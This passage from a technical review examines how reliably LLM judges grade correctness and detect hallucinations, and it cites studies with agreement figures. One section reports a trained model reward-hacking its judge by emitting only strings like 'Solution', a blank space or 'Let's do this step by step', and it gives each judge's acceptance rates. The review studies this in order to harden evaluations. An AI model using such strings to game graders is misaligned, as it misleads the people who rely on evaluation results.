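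These judges, which are now old, often accepted partly correct answers, such as under-specified ones. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs, and the answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" was under-specified because it didn't say which Edward, Mary or Elizabeth. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of under-specified answers. Llama-3 70B rejected 97% and 23%, respectively.

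The judges also tended to mark doubtful answers correct. Thakur and colleagues modeled each judge as giving the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise marking the answer correct with probability P₊, whatever the answer is. Most of the judges had a P₊ well above 0.5. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B both had a P_c of 0.87, but P₊ was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for Llama-3 70B.

Even so, the best judges wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted. This can happen when most of the answers are correct. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are correct. By these figures, GPT-4 Turbo would reject 800 × 0.13 × 0.31 = 32 correct answers and accept 200 × 0.13 × 0.69 = 18 incorrect ones, so it would slightly underestimate the model's accuracy. If only 200 answers were correct, it would reject 8 of them and accept 72 incorrect ones, overestimating the model's accuracy by a much larger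 margin.

Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, also had judges mark answers true or false against a reference. On three sets of questions, their five judges had kappas of 0.73 to 0.97 with the human majority. They attribute the lower range on TriviaQA, 0.30 to 0.76, mainly to how kappa behaves when one label is much more common than the other. On questions about recent events, the judges' macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both labels equal weight, was 0.61 to 0.84, compared with 0.90 to 0.99 on a set of older facts. In one case, the reference for the date of an American football game was 24 November 2024 and the answer was 1 January 2023. The judge marked the answer true and wrote that the date matched.

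Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, an LLM judge compared GPT-4o's answers with official ones. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of the answers, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It therefore put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, while the humans put it at 72%. These figures give a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.88 between two human raters. The judge sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but under-specified, a kind of answer the 2024 judges usually accepted.

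Whoever writes the rubric partly decides how much credit such an answer deserves, and experts disagree about this too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one answer to a Thai bar exam question reached an acceptable result without citing the decisive section of the law. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points, and three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6.

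### Judging correctness without a reference

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. Six models answered 200 questions, of which 160 were written by financial professionals, with worked solutions, and 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Human annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses, counting a response as wrong if any part was wrong. The study dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models also served as judges, so the study could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

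The table shows the judges' kappa with the human annotators on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference shown to the judge | All judgments | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's answer, verified as correct | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

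Without a reference, kappa was 0.56 when the judge had answered the question correctly and 0.22 when it hadn't. A judge that can't solve a problem has to rely on how plausible the response looks, and a response that makes the same mistake as the judge will look correct to it.

The missing reference does not account for all of this drop, because kappa also fell from 0.74 to 0.57 even when the judge had a human-written solution. That may be because the questions judges get wrong are harder to grade, or because weaker judges get more questions wrong. But the drop without a reference was twice as large. A judge may also be able to grade an answer to a problem it can't solve, since some answers are easier to check than to find. For example, it can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors.

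A judge can write its own reference answer before it sees the response, which helped GPT-4 on simple arithmetic in 2023. This can't help much when the judge's own solution is wrong. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references for questions it had failed, its kappa for picking the correct response out of two was only 0.16. Krumdick and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge better with human-written references than GPT-4o could without them. However, each of the finance questions took about an hour to write and verify together with its solution.

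These judges date from 2024. Stronger judges can solve more problems, but a reference still helped in more recent work. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5) on 500 pairs. The judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference's advantage arose because the correct answers under review repeated it. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and reported the problem their title describes, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*.

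A reference is less useful when many different answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that, in an experiment with 310 summaries, a judge marked more correct sentences as wrong when it had a reference summary. The evidence is weak, because the increase was statistically significant under one way of scoring the verdicts (p = 0.047) but not another (p = 0.133).

JudgeBench, a test that Tan and colleagues released in 2024, measures how well judges assess correctness without a reference answer. It uses existing questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming whose answers a program can check. A strong model answers each question several times, and the program sorts the responses into correct and incorrect. Each test item pairs a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. Both come from the same model, so their style offers few clues about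 which is correct. The answer key determines the correct response, so the test doesn't depend on human preferences. The judge sees each pair in both orders, without the key. When the test was released, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

A coin toss gets half of such pairs right, so 75% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of only 0.5. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on JudgeBench, MT-Bench and RewardBench, and concluded that raw agreement systematically overstates how well judges tell responses apart.

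### When the reference is wrong

References contain mistakes too. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. When they edited the human-written solutions to make the final answers wrong, kappa fell to 0.21 (see the table above), less than half its value without a reference. Kappa was just as low on questions the judge had answered correctly on its own.

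Judges often follow a wrong reference, but they can also reject answers that match one, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced correct references with false ones and counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference shown. Half of the answers matched, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false reference was a random answer of the same type, such as one person's name in place of another's. Rejecting a matching answer was the typical failure across the 13 judges.

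The cause seems to be a conflict between the reference and what the judge learned in training. Accuracy hardly changed when a false reference matched the judge's own answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples and writing more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. Badshah and Sajjad describe a case in which a judge overrode a correct reference. The question was which German foreign minister had signed the Treaty of Versailles. The answer and the reference were both Hermann Müller, but Mistral 7B rejected the answer and claimed that Gustav Stresemann had signed it.

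A judge is more likely to follow a false reference when the reference is plausible. On one set of everyday questions, Llama-3.3-70B graded 93% of answers in line with a plausible false reference, but only 64% in line with a random one. The mistakes in real answer keys are usually plausible, so judges are likely to follow many of them.

Newer models follow references more closely. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the tests by Lee and colleagues. With random references on science questions, Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points, but the version that reasons before answering lost 14. The results support the researchers' claim that larger models were not more robust, but training a model to reason seems to help a lot. Following the reference closely helps when the facts have changed since the judge was trained. It also makes newer judges more likely to mark a correct answer wrong when the reference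 is wrong, so checking the references becomes more important.

### Replies that pass without answering

Thakur and colleagues also gave their judges replies that contained no answer. Most judges rejected replies that merely repeated the question, but several accepted "Yes" or "Sure", and Llama-2 70B did so often. The researchers suspected that a judge given an irrelevant reply might grade the reference answer instead. Some judges also rejected replies that were identical to a reference answer.

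Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a more serious case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a model on mathematics and other reasoning problems, rewarding it when a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked its response as matching the reference answer. Early in the training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", because the judge kept accepting it.

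The researchers then tried ten such strings, including a single space and a colon, on five sets of reasoning problems. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these strings, which was always an error.

| Judge | Average over all strings and problem sets | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
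| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned for grading) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM (fine-tuned, with empty openings added) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on a blank space, which it accepted as the solution to 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics set. Among seven Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters rarely accepted such strings and graded ordinary responses well, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted the strings more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models sometimes solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. This resembles the explanation offered for "Sure" a year earlier, but neither study tested its explanation directly.

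Having the judge reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help, but further training did. The researchers generated solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as a wrong answer. They added these to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them to produce Master-RM. Most of the improvement may have come from general practice at grading, because Multi-sub RM, trained on the ordinary examples alone, accepted the strings only 1.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the original model. The fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt, which could account for some of the difference. Master-RM agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of ordinary responses, so it wasn't just rejecting everything.

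A filter that blocks strings known to fool a judge would take fewer resources, but it is easy to get around. A search for sentences similar to those strings found "Let's do this step by step", which GPT-4o accepted as the correct answer to half the problems in a school arithmetic set.

Evaluation teams can test for this weakness without human labels. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, sends its judges three control answers for every case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. A working judge should give the first a high score and the other two low scores. The solution to a different case is a particularly good control because it is written like a competent legal opinion but addresses the wrong dispute.

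### Checking the judges of two 2026 benchmarks

Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, have one short correct answer per question, so the judge only has to check whether the response matches it. Others have a list of criteria for each question, and the judge decides which ones the response meets. How well this works depends a great deal on the criteria, as two recent examples suggest.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find flaws in proposals for changes to large software projects and suggest fixes. Its criteria come from expert reviewers' earlier discussions of each proposal. *MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tests advice on sport and health, such as training plans, with criteria that cover safety, scientific accuracy and fit with the user's situation. Both papers compare LLM judges with people.

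| | *SLR-Eval* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision | Does the response state this flaw or fix? | How many points does the response earn on this criterion? |
| Sample | 852 verdicts on 28 responses | 300 criteria on 30 responses |
| Human standard | Two reviewers, each taken separately | One reference, settled by a senior expert from three experts' scores |
| Meaning of "agreement" | Same verdict | Scores no more than 0.2 apart |
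| Judges | 89.9% (kappa 0.74) | 62%, 64% and 76% |
| Humans | 89.6% (kappa 0.75) | 81%, 86% and 86% |

In *SLR-Eval*, a single judge matches a human reviewer about as well as the two human reviewers match each other. The judges in *MoveBench* fall short of the experts, but the two papers' figures are not on the same scale. The *MoveBench* percentages are not corrected for chance, and converting them to kappa would require the full distribution of scores. The researchers also chose the tolerance of 0.2 themselves, and its effect depends on how many points a criterion is worth.

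The comparison between experts and judges in the coaching benchmark is also tilted towards the experts, because their own scores went into the reference. Suppose that three experts give yes-or-no labels, that each is right 80% of the time independently of the others, and that the reference is their majority vote. Each expert then matches the reference 84% of the time, but a fourth person who is just as accurate matches it only 74% of the time. The real procedure was more complicated, but the bias probably runs in the same direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 76% may therefore be close to what an outside expert would achieve. The 62% for GPT-5.2 is harder to explain away. (The 64% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet counts 20 criteria with no recorded result as failures, and without them it is 69%.)

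The tasks also differ. Each software criterion is a self-contained yes-or-no question that specifies which near misses get no credit, and two researchers had checked it against the original discussion. Judging it is close to matching an answer to a reference. Judging whether a training plan has a balanced workload is a matter of degree and requires some knowledge of training. The software benchmark also used newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so we can't tell from the published results how much of the difference is due to the criteria and how much to the models.

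Judges that agree well with reviewers can still be consistently biased in one direction. *SLR-Eval* scores responses by combining nine verdicts, three from each of three models. This panel marked 22% of the criteria as met, while the two reviewers marked 28% and 32%. On the 763 criteria where the reviewers agreed, the panel differed from them 32 times, each time withholding credit they had given. The judges' instructions may be part of the reason, since they tell the judges to give no credit for partial coverage and to infer nothing that the response doesn't state.

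Using a panel raised kappa only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.80 with one reviewer and from 0.72 to 0.74 with the other. On Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, the median score of three LLM judges never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. This comparison favours the single judge, because they picked it using the same data.

Panels help less when their members make the same mistakes. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses criteria written by physicians. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at 92 HealthBench items on which a decision model's verdict differed from the human label. Three conventional LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The judges may share a weakness, but some human labels may also be wrong or debatable, which would make good judges appear to fail together.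 People would need to review those items again to distinguish between these explanations.

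## How well do judges detect hallucination?

People use "hallucination" for both factual errors and statements that the source doesn't support, and an answer can have one fault without the other, as in the library example. Before asking how well a judge detects hallucinations, a team has to decide which fault it means and check that the judge's prompt describes the same one.

### Two definitions

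*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives the two criteria as formulas. R is the reference answer, c is a single claim in the answer under review, and a value of 1 means the answer under review is hallucinated.

Faithfulness: y = 1 if, for at least one claim c, R ⊭ c

Factual correctness: y = 1 if, for at least one claim c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false

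R ⊭ c means the reference doesn't give enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means it contradicts the claim. A specific claim is one that someone could check, such as a name, a date or a number.

In the library example, suppose that the reference answer is just "1978" and that the library was in Mill Lane before it moved.

| Answer | Faithfulness to the reference | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
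| "1978." | Sound | Sound |
| "1987." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "1978. It was in Castle Street before that." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "1978. It was in Mill Lane before that." | Hallucinated | Sound |
| "I'm not sure." | Sound | Sound |

The criteria give different results only for Mill Lane, a true detail that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. Verbose models often add such details when they answer a quiz question whose reference is a single name or date.

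If the reference is correct, the criteria can disagree only in this direction, because a correct reference never supports a false claim. But an answer can be faithful and still false if its source is wrong, like the council's misprinted leaflet.

The right criterion depends on the task. A contract summary should contain only what is in the contract, so faithfulness is the natural choice. For a quiz question with a one-word reference, a team usually wants to know whether the answer is true.

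### What happens when the prompt uses the wrong criterion

Valjakka and colleagues had three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answer the same 300 questions. About a third of the questions came from each of TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite popular misconceptions). One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking up details that the reference answer didn't settle. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The first person found factual errors in 401 answers and none in the other 499.

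Seven judges then labelled the same answers using two main prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or fails to support, and it ruled out outside knowledge. The factual prompt stated that a detail missing from the reference is not a contradiction, and had the judge answer a short series of yes-or-no questions. In the table, each kappa range covers the three models that wrote the answers, and each arrow points from the result with the faithfulness prompt to the result with the factual prompt.

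| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | False alarms among 499 sound answers | Misses among 401 factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 to 0.59 | 0.60 to 0.69 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
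| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 to 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.61 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.47 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

GPT-5.4 changed the most. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 sound ones, which is why its kappa there was only 0.02. (Judge B in the earlier worked example of kappa has GPT-5.4's counts on Llama-3-8B's answers with this prompt. Judge A has GPT-5-mini's counts with the factual prompt.)

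These flags should not all be counted as mistakes by GPT-5.4, because the prompt told it to flag unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same prompt but passed most of the sound answers, so it seems to have applied the instruction more loosely. That happens to help a team checking factual correctness, but it might be a defect for a team checking faithfulness. The study can't determine whether it is, because it has no human labels for faithfulness.

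The factual prompt also led all seven judges to miss more factual errors, with GPT-5.4's misses rising from 4 to 47. A one-word reference can't show whether an added detail is true, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, whereas the annotators could search the web.

The two prompts differed in length and layout as well as in criterion. To separate these effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual one, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers. These are the kappas with the human labels:

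| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Switching from the faithfulness criterion to the factual one raised kappa by about 0.3 with the short prompts and 0.4 with the structured ones. Adding structure lowered agreement under the faithfulness criterion and made little difference under the factual one. The rule in the short factual prompt is only two sentences long, so a team could probably fix most of the problem by telling the judge that true information missing from the reference is not a hallucination.

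Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether true additions caused the false alarms. They took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had a language model delete everything except the core answer, without rewording it. After a human check, 138 pairs remained, and the average length had fallen from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers but only 32 of the shortened ones. The additions therefore explain more than half of these false alarms.

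The small local judges were less reliable. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B improved with the factual prompt but stayed well below the best judges. Llama-3-8B went from too many false alarms to too many misses, overlooking 117 of the 153 factual errors in Mistral-7B's answers. It had passed a test of six simple hand-made cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so a few such cases are evidently a poor substitute for a validation set of real answers.

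Longer answers were harder for every judge. The three best judges with the factual prompt disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Since even these longer answers are only a paragraph long, the study's agreement figures may be too optimistic for judges that grade long reports.

The exact figures also depend on one annotator, with whom the second annotator disagreed on 29 of 300 answers. They come from English questions with short references, answered by three small models from 2024. Stronger models may make subtler errors that are harder for a judge to catch. The effect of the criterion is better supported than any one judge's kappa, because it was large for several judges and remained after controlling for prompt structure.

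### Overlap scores and entailment models

Researchers who build hallucination detectors often label their test answers with a script instead of a judge. A typical script accepts an answer if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, is above 0.3 or 0.5. Valjakka and colleagues tried this on their 900 answers, using the rest of the data to choose the cut-off for each part. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.47, and 195 of the 258 errors were missed hallucinations.

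Entailment models made the opposite error, flagging too many sound answers. An entailment model is a classifier that reads two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given the reference as the first text and the answer as the second, an 11-billion-parameter model flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers at the usual cut-off, for a kappa of 0.03 to 0.05. Lowering the cut-off to almost zero raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40. A one-word reference can't imply a whole paragraph, so the model in effect applies the faithfulness criterion even if the team intended a different one. It is better suited to comparing a statement with a full document, as claim-level systems do.

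### Checking an answer claim by claim

A paragraph may contain nine true statements and one false one, and a judge that reads it in a single pass can overlook the false one. Claim-level checking splits the work into four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. Find the evidence that bears on each claim.
3. Judge each claim against its evidence.
4. Combine the verdicts into a verdict on the whole answer.

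Two recent systems that check faithfulness do this differently. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) checks conversations in which each reply should rest on a retrieved document, and uses a language model for every step. HallDetect, presented in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), uses a language model only for splitting, and a small entailment model does the judging.

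A good split of a text into claims includes what each sentence takes for granted. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", VISTA extracts one claim about the speaker's ignorance and another about embroidery. But a claim can lose its meaning when it is separated from its context. Suppose a chatbot mentions a brother who lives out of town and later says that the brother lives in the city. Read separately, the two claims could refer to two brothers. On a set of conversations with such contradictions, VISTA with GPT-5 found 15% of them. When Lewis and colleagues added the whole conversation to the later prompts, it found 86%, about as many as a single-pass judge (87%). Similarly, in HallDetect, pronouns can produce false contradictions when they are separated from the nouns they refer to.

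**Finding evidence.** HallDetect divides the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping passages, and compares each claim with all of them to catch both support spread over a whole article and a contradiction in a single sentence. When no document is supplied, a checker has to search for evidence, and a failed search can change the verdict. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly named Taylor Momsen as the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in a film about the Grinch. The checker called the answer a hallucination when the search returned no passage about her, but accepted it when given a relevant passage.

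**Judging each claim.** VISTA first decides whether the document or an earlier verified claim supports the new claim. If neither does, it sorts the claim into one of four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, outside the scope of checking (mostly opinions), or an admission of not knowing. Many benchmarks treat all four as hallucinations, which means that "I love embroidery" counts against a chatbot. HallDetect uses a number instead:

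score(c) = highest P(entails) − highest P(contradicts)

The system takes each maximum over all the passages, so the best support and the strongest contradiction may come from different passages. A claim that no passage mentions scores close to 0. Because the system checks up to 31 passages, a sound claim can get a low score if the entailment model wrongly classifies just one of them as a contradiction.

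**Combining the verdicts.** In its main tests, VISTA marks a reply as unfaithful if even one claim lacks support. HallDetect takes the geometric mean of the claim scores and subtracts it from 1:

hallucination score = 1 − (score(c₁) × … × score(cₙ))^(1/n)

If three claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their geometric mean is 0.42, so the hallucination score is 0.58 and the answer fails at the cut-off of 0.5. With an ordinary average, which is 0.6, the hallucination score would be 0.4 and the answer would pass. If any claim scores 0 or less, the hallucination score is 1.

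Strict rules like these cause more false alarms in longer answers. If a judge correctly passes 95% of sound claims and its errors are independent, an answer with 20 sound claims passes only 36% of the time. Reporting the share of unsupported claims avoids this problem but doesn't show whether any of them is serious.

### How much does splitting help?

Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with a single-pass judge on four sets of conversations, using eight language models. VISTA was more accurate in 30 of the 32 comparisons. The table shows accuracy for four of the models, with the single-pass judge first and VISTA second.

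| Test set | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 57.4 → 60.2 | 53.2 → 59.6 | 55.8 → 62.4 | 46.4 → 64.4 |
| BEGIN | 70.0 → 87.2 | 70.8 → 84.6 | 79.0 → 77.4 | 46.8 → 80.6 |
| FaithDial | 64.7 → 79.5 | 55.5 → 81.7 | 72.9 → 72.4 | 35.9 → 75.7 |
| FADE | 59.5 → 63.4 | 62.1 → 65.3 | 62.3 → 65.1 | 47.7 → 64.8 |

Some of these gains are due in large part to a weak baseline. As a single-pass judge, Qwen3-32B was right on only 35.9% of FaithDial replies, so reversing all its verdicts would have given 64.1%. VISTA's prompts also contained worked examples, which the single-pass judge didn't get. Removing them lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on FaithDial from 81.7% to 70.2%, a loss of more than two-fifths of its gain. Splitting text into claims is also not enough by itself. FActScore, a 2023 method that does this but ignores the conversation, was 59.8% accurate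 on BEGIN with DeepSeek-V3, worse than the single-pass judge.

The labels in these test sets are also doubtful. Three linguistics students relabelled 227 replies claim by claim and disagreed with the original labels on 60 of them. In 52 of those cases, they found unsupported or subjective content in a reply that had originally passed. VISTA with GPT-5 agreed with the students' labels on 92.5% of replies. Always giving the more common verdict would have scored 83.3%, so this result is less impressive than it looks, but it suggests that scoring against the original labels had underestimated the judge's accuracy.

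Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect with 2024 language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on a home graphics card. On news summaries, HallDetect had an F1 of 0.73 to 0.77. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are right). A single-pass judge that reasoned step by step had an F1 of 0.32 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.59 with Gemma-2-9B.

F1 rewards a system that flags nearly everything when hallucinations are common. If half the summaries in a test are unfaithful, flagging all of them gives a precision of 0.5, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful summaries, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were right. The same entailment model, applied once to the whole article and summary, had a precision of 0.83 and caught 52%. Splitting the text thus bought far more sensitivity at the price of many false alarms.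 (The comparison also changed how the article was divided, so the gain may not come from the claims alone.)

On summaries of meetings and interviews, HallDetect's best precision was 0.22, so nearly four in five flags were wrong. On biomedical questions, simpler methods sometimes beat it. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't compare it with MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, or with any full-size judge. The results support claim-level checking for teams that have to use small, compressed models, but they don't show that it would improve a frontier judge.

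Splitting a response into claims also adds time. VISTA takes 10 seconds to 3 minutes per FaithDial conversation, depending on the model. But splitting shows a reviewer which claim failed, which may be worth the wait even when the overall verdict is no more accurate.

### A judge with the answer and the evidence

Su and colleagues needed labels to compare methods that detect hallucinations, meaning factual errors, from a model's internal signals with methods that look for outside evidence. Their labelling judge, the 2024 model Qwen2.5-32B, received the question, the correct answers and a passage of evidence, and decided whether a reply was consistent with them.

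Four students checked 1,602 of the judge's labels. They agreed with 97.4% of the 890 "hallucination" labels and 99.0% of the 712 others. That is about 30 disagreements and a kappa of about 0.96, well above the kappa of any judge in the study by Valjakka and colleagues.

The conditions were unusually favourable to the judge. The questions had short factual answers, and the evidence could settle details that a reference answer alone would leave open. Su and colleagues removed replies where the model declined to answer. The students were checking labels the judge had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree. Even so, the result shows how much easier the task becomes when the judge doesn't have to remember or search for anything.

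Checkers that had to find their own evidence did much worse. Su and colleagues also tested language models that searched Wikipedia and then judged the same replies. These checkers scored from 0.49 to 0.81, depending on the question set and the model that wrote the replies. The score is the probability that the checker ranks a false reply as more suspicious than a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

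### Current results on grounded answers

LLM-AggreFact is the most widely used test of how well judges assess faithfulness to a supplied document. It combines 11 datasets, and each of its 29,320 test items pairs a document with a claim and a human label. The usual score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets. The table gives recent leaderboard results from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) and the result *HalluGuard* (2025) reports for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open-weight model.

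| System | Average of 11 | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | ExpertQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 87.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 90.5 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6 | 69.1 | 60.2 | 85.9 |

GauntletScore combines three models from different providers, and the next three systems are decision models. The best average in November 2026 was only about two points above Qwen3-32B's from a year earlier. Scores also vary widely between datasets. Judges do well on RAGTruth, whose answers are based on retrieved text, but all five systems score about 60% on ExpertQA, not far above guessing. Since such different systems score about the same on ExpertQA, the dataset's labels or evidence may be part of the problem. Lewis and colleagues' relabelling makes this plausible, though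 they didn't examine ExpertQA.

Combining three models in GauntletScore helped only slightly. It beat two of them by 1.7 and 2.2 points, and much of that lead came from the news summaries. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore scored 80.0 and the third model, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 79.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hobbs and Hinson also report error rates by type, which matter more to a team than the average. Used alone, each of the two decision models in their system passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, such a judge would catch about 67 of them but also wrongly flag about 99 supported ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

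Error rates of this size also affect published hallucination rates. According to Hobbs and Hinson, in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on Vectara's summarization leaderboard. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. A judge that wrongly flagged 11% of faithful summaries would give an 11% hallucination rate to a model that never hallucinated. Differences of a few points therefore mean little unless the judge's error rates are known.

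In Google's FACTS Grounding test, models write long answers based on a document, and judge models check whether the answers are faithful to it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36.2% for o3. The 0.6-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is smaller than the sampling error of about 2 points, and mistakes by the judges add further uncertainty.

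Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on a related test in the same suite, which uses questions about images. The judge looked for contradictions with a list of facts, the image or common knowledge, so this was a test of factual correctness. It found 78% of the cases that people had marked as contradictions, and 63% of its flags were right. A separate verdict covered whether the response included the essential facts, without which a model could earn a perfect score by saying almost nothing.

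Reports with web citations are harder to judge, because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of pages. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) extracted the cited claims from reports by 14 models, fetched each page and had a judge decide whether it supported the claim. For the frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the judge found support for only 39% to 77% of claims.

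Some of these failures may come from the method. When a citation stands at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the writer didn't mean it to support. A sentence that draws on two pages may also fail when checked against each page separately. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand but report no agreement rate, sensitivity or specificity, so the percentages are hard to interpret. The contrast between relevant pages and unsupported claims is still too large to dismiss.

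## Can a judge score several attributes separately?

In the study of cited reports, the judge rated most of the linked pages relevant but far fewer of the claims supported, so its two scores carried different information. Sub-scores can also be redundant. If a judge gives an answer 4 each for correctness, completeness and clarity, it may have assessed the three attributes separately, or it may have repeated one overall rating.

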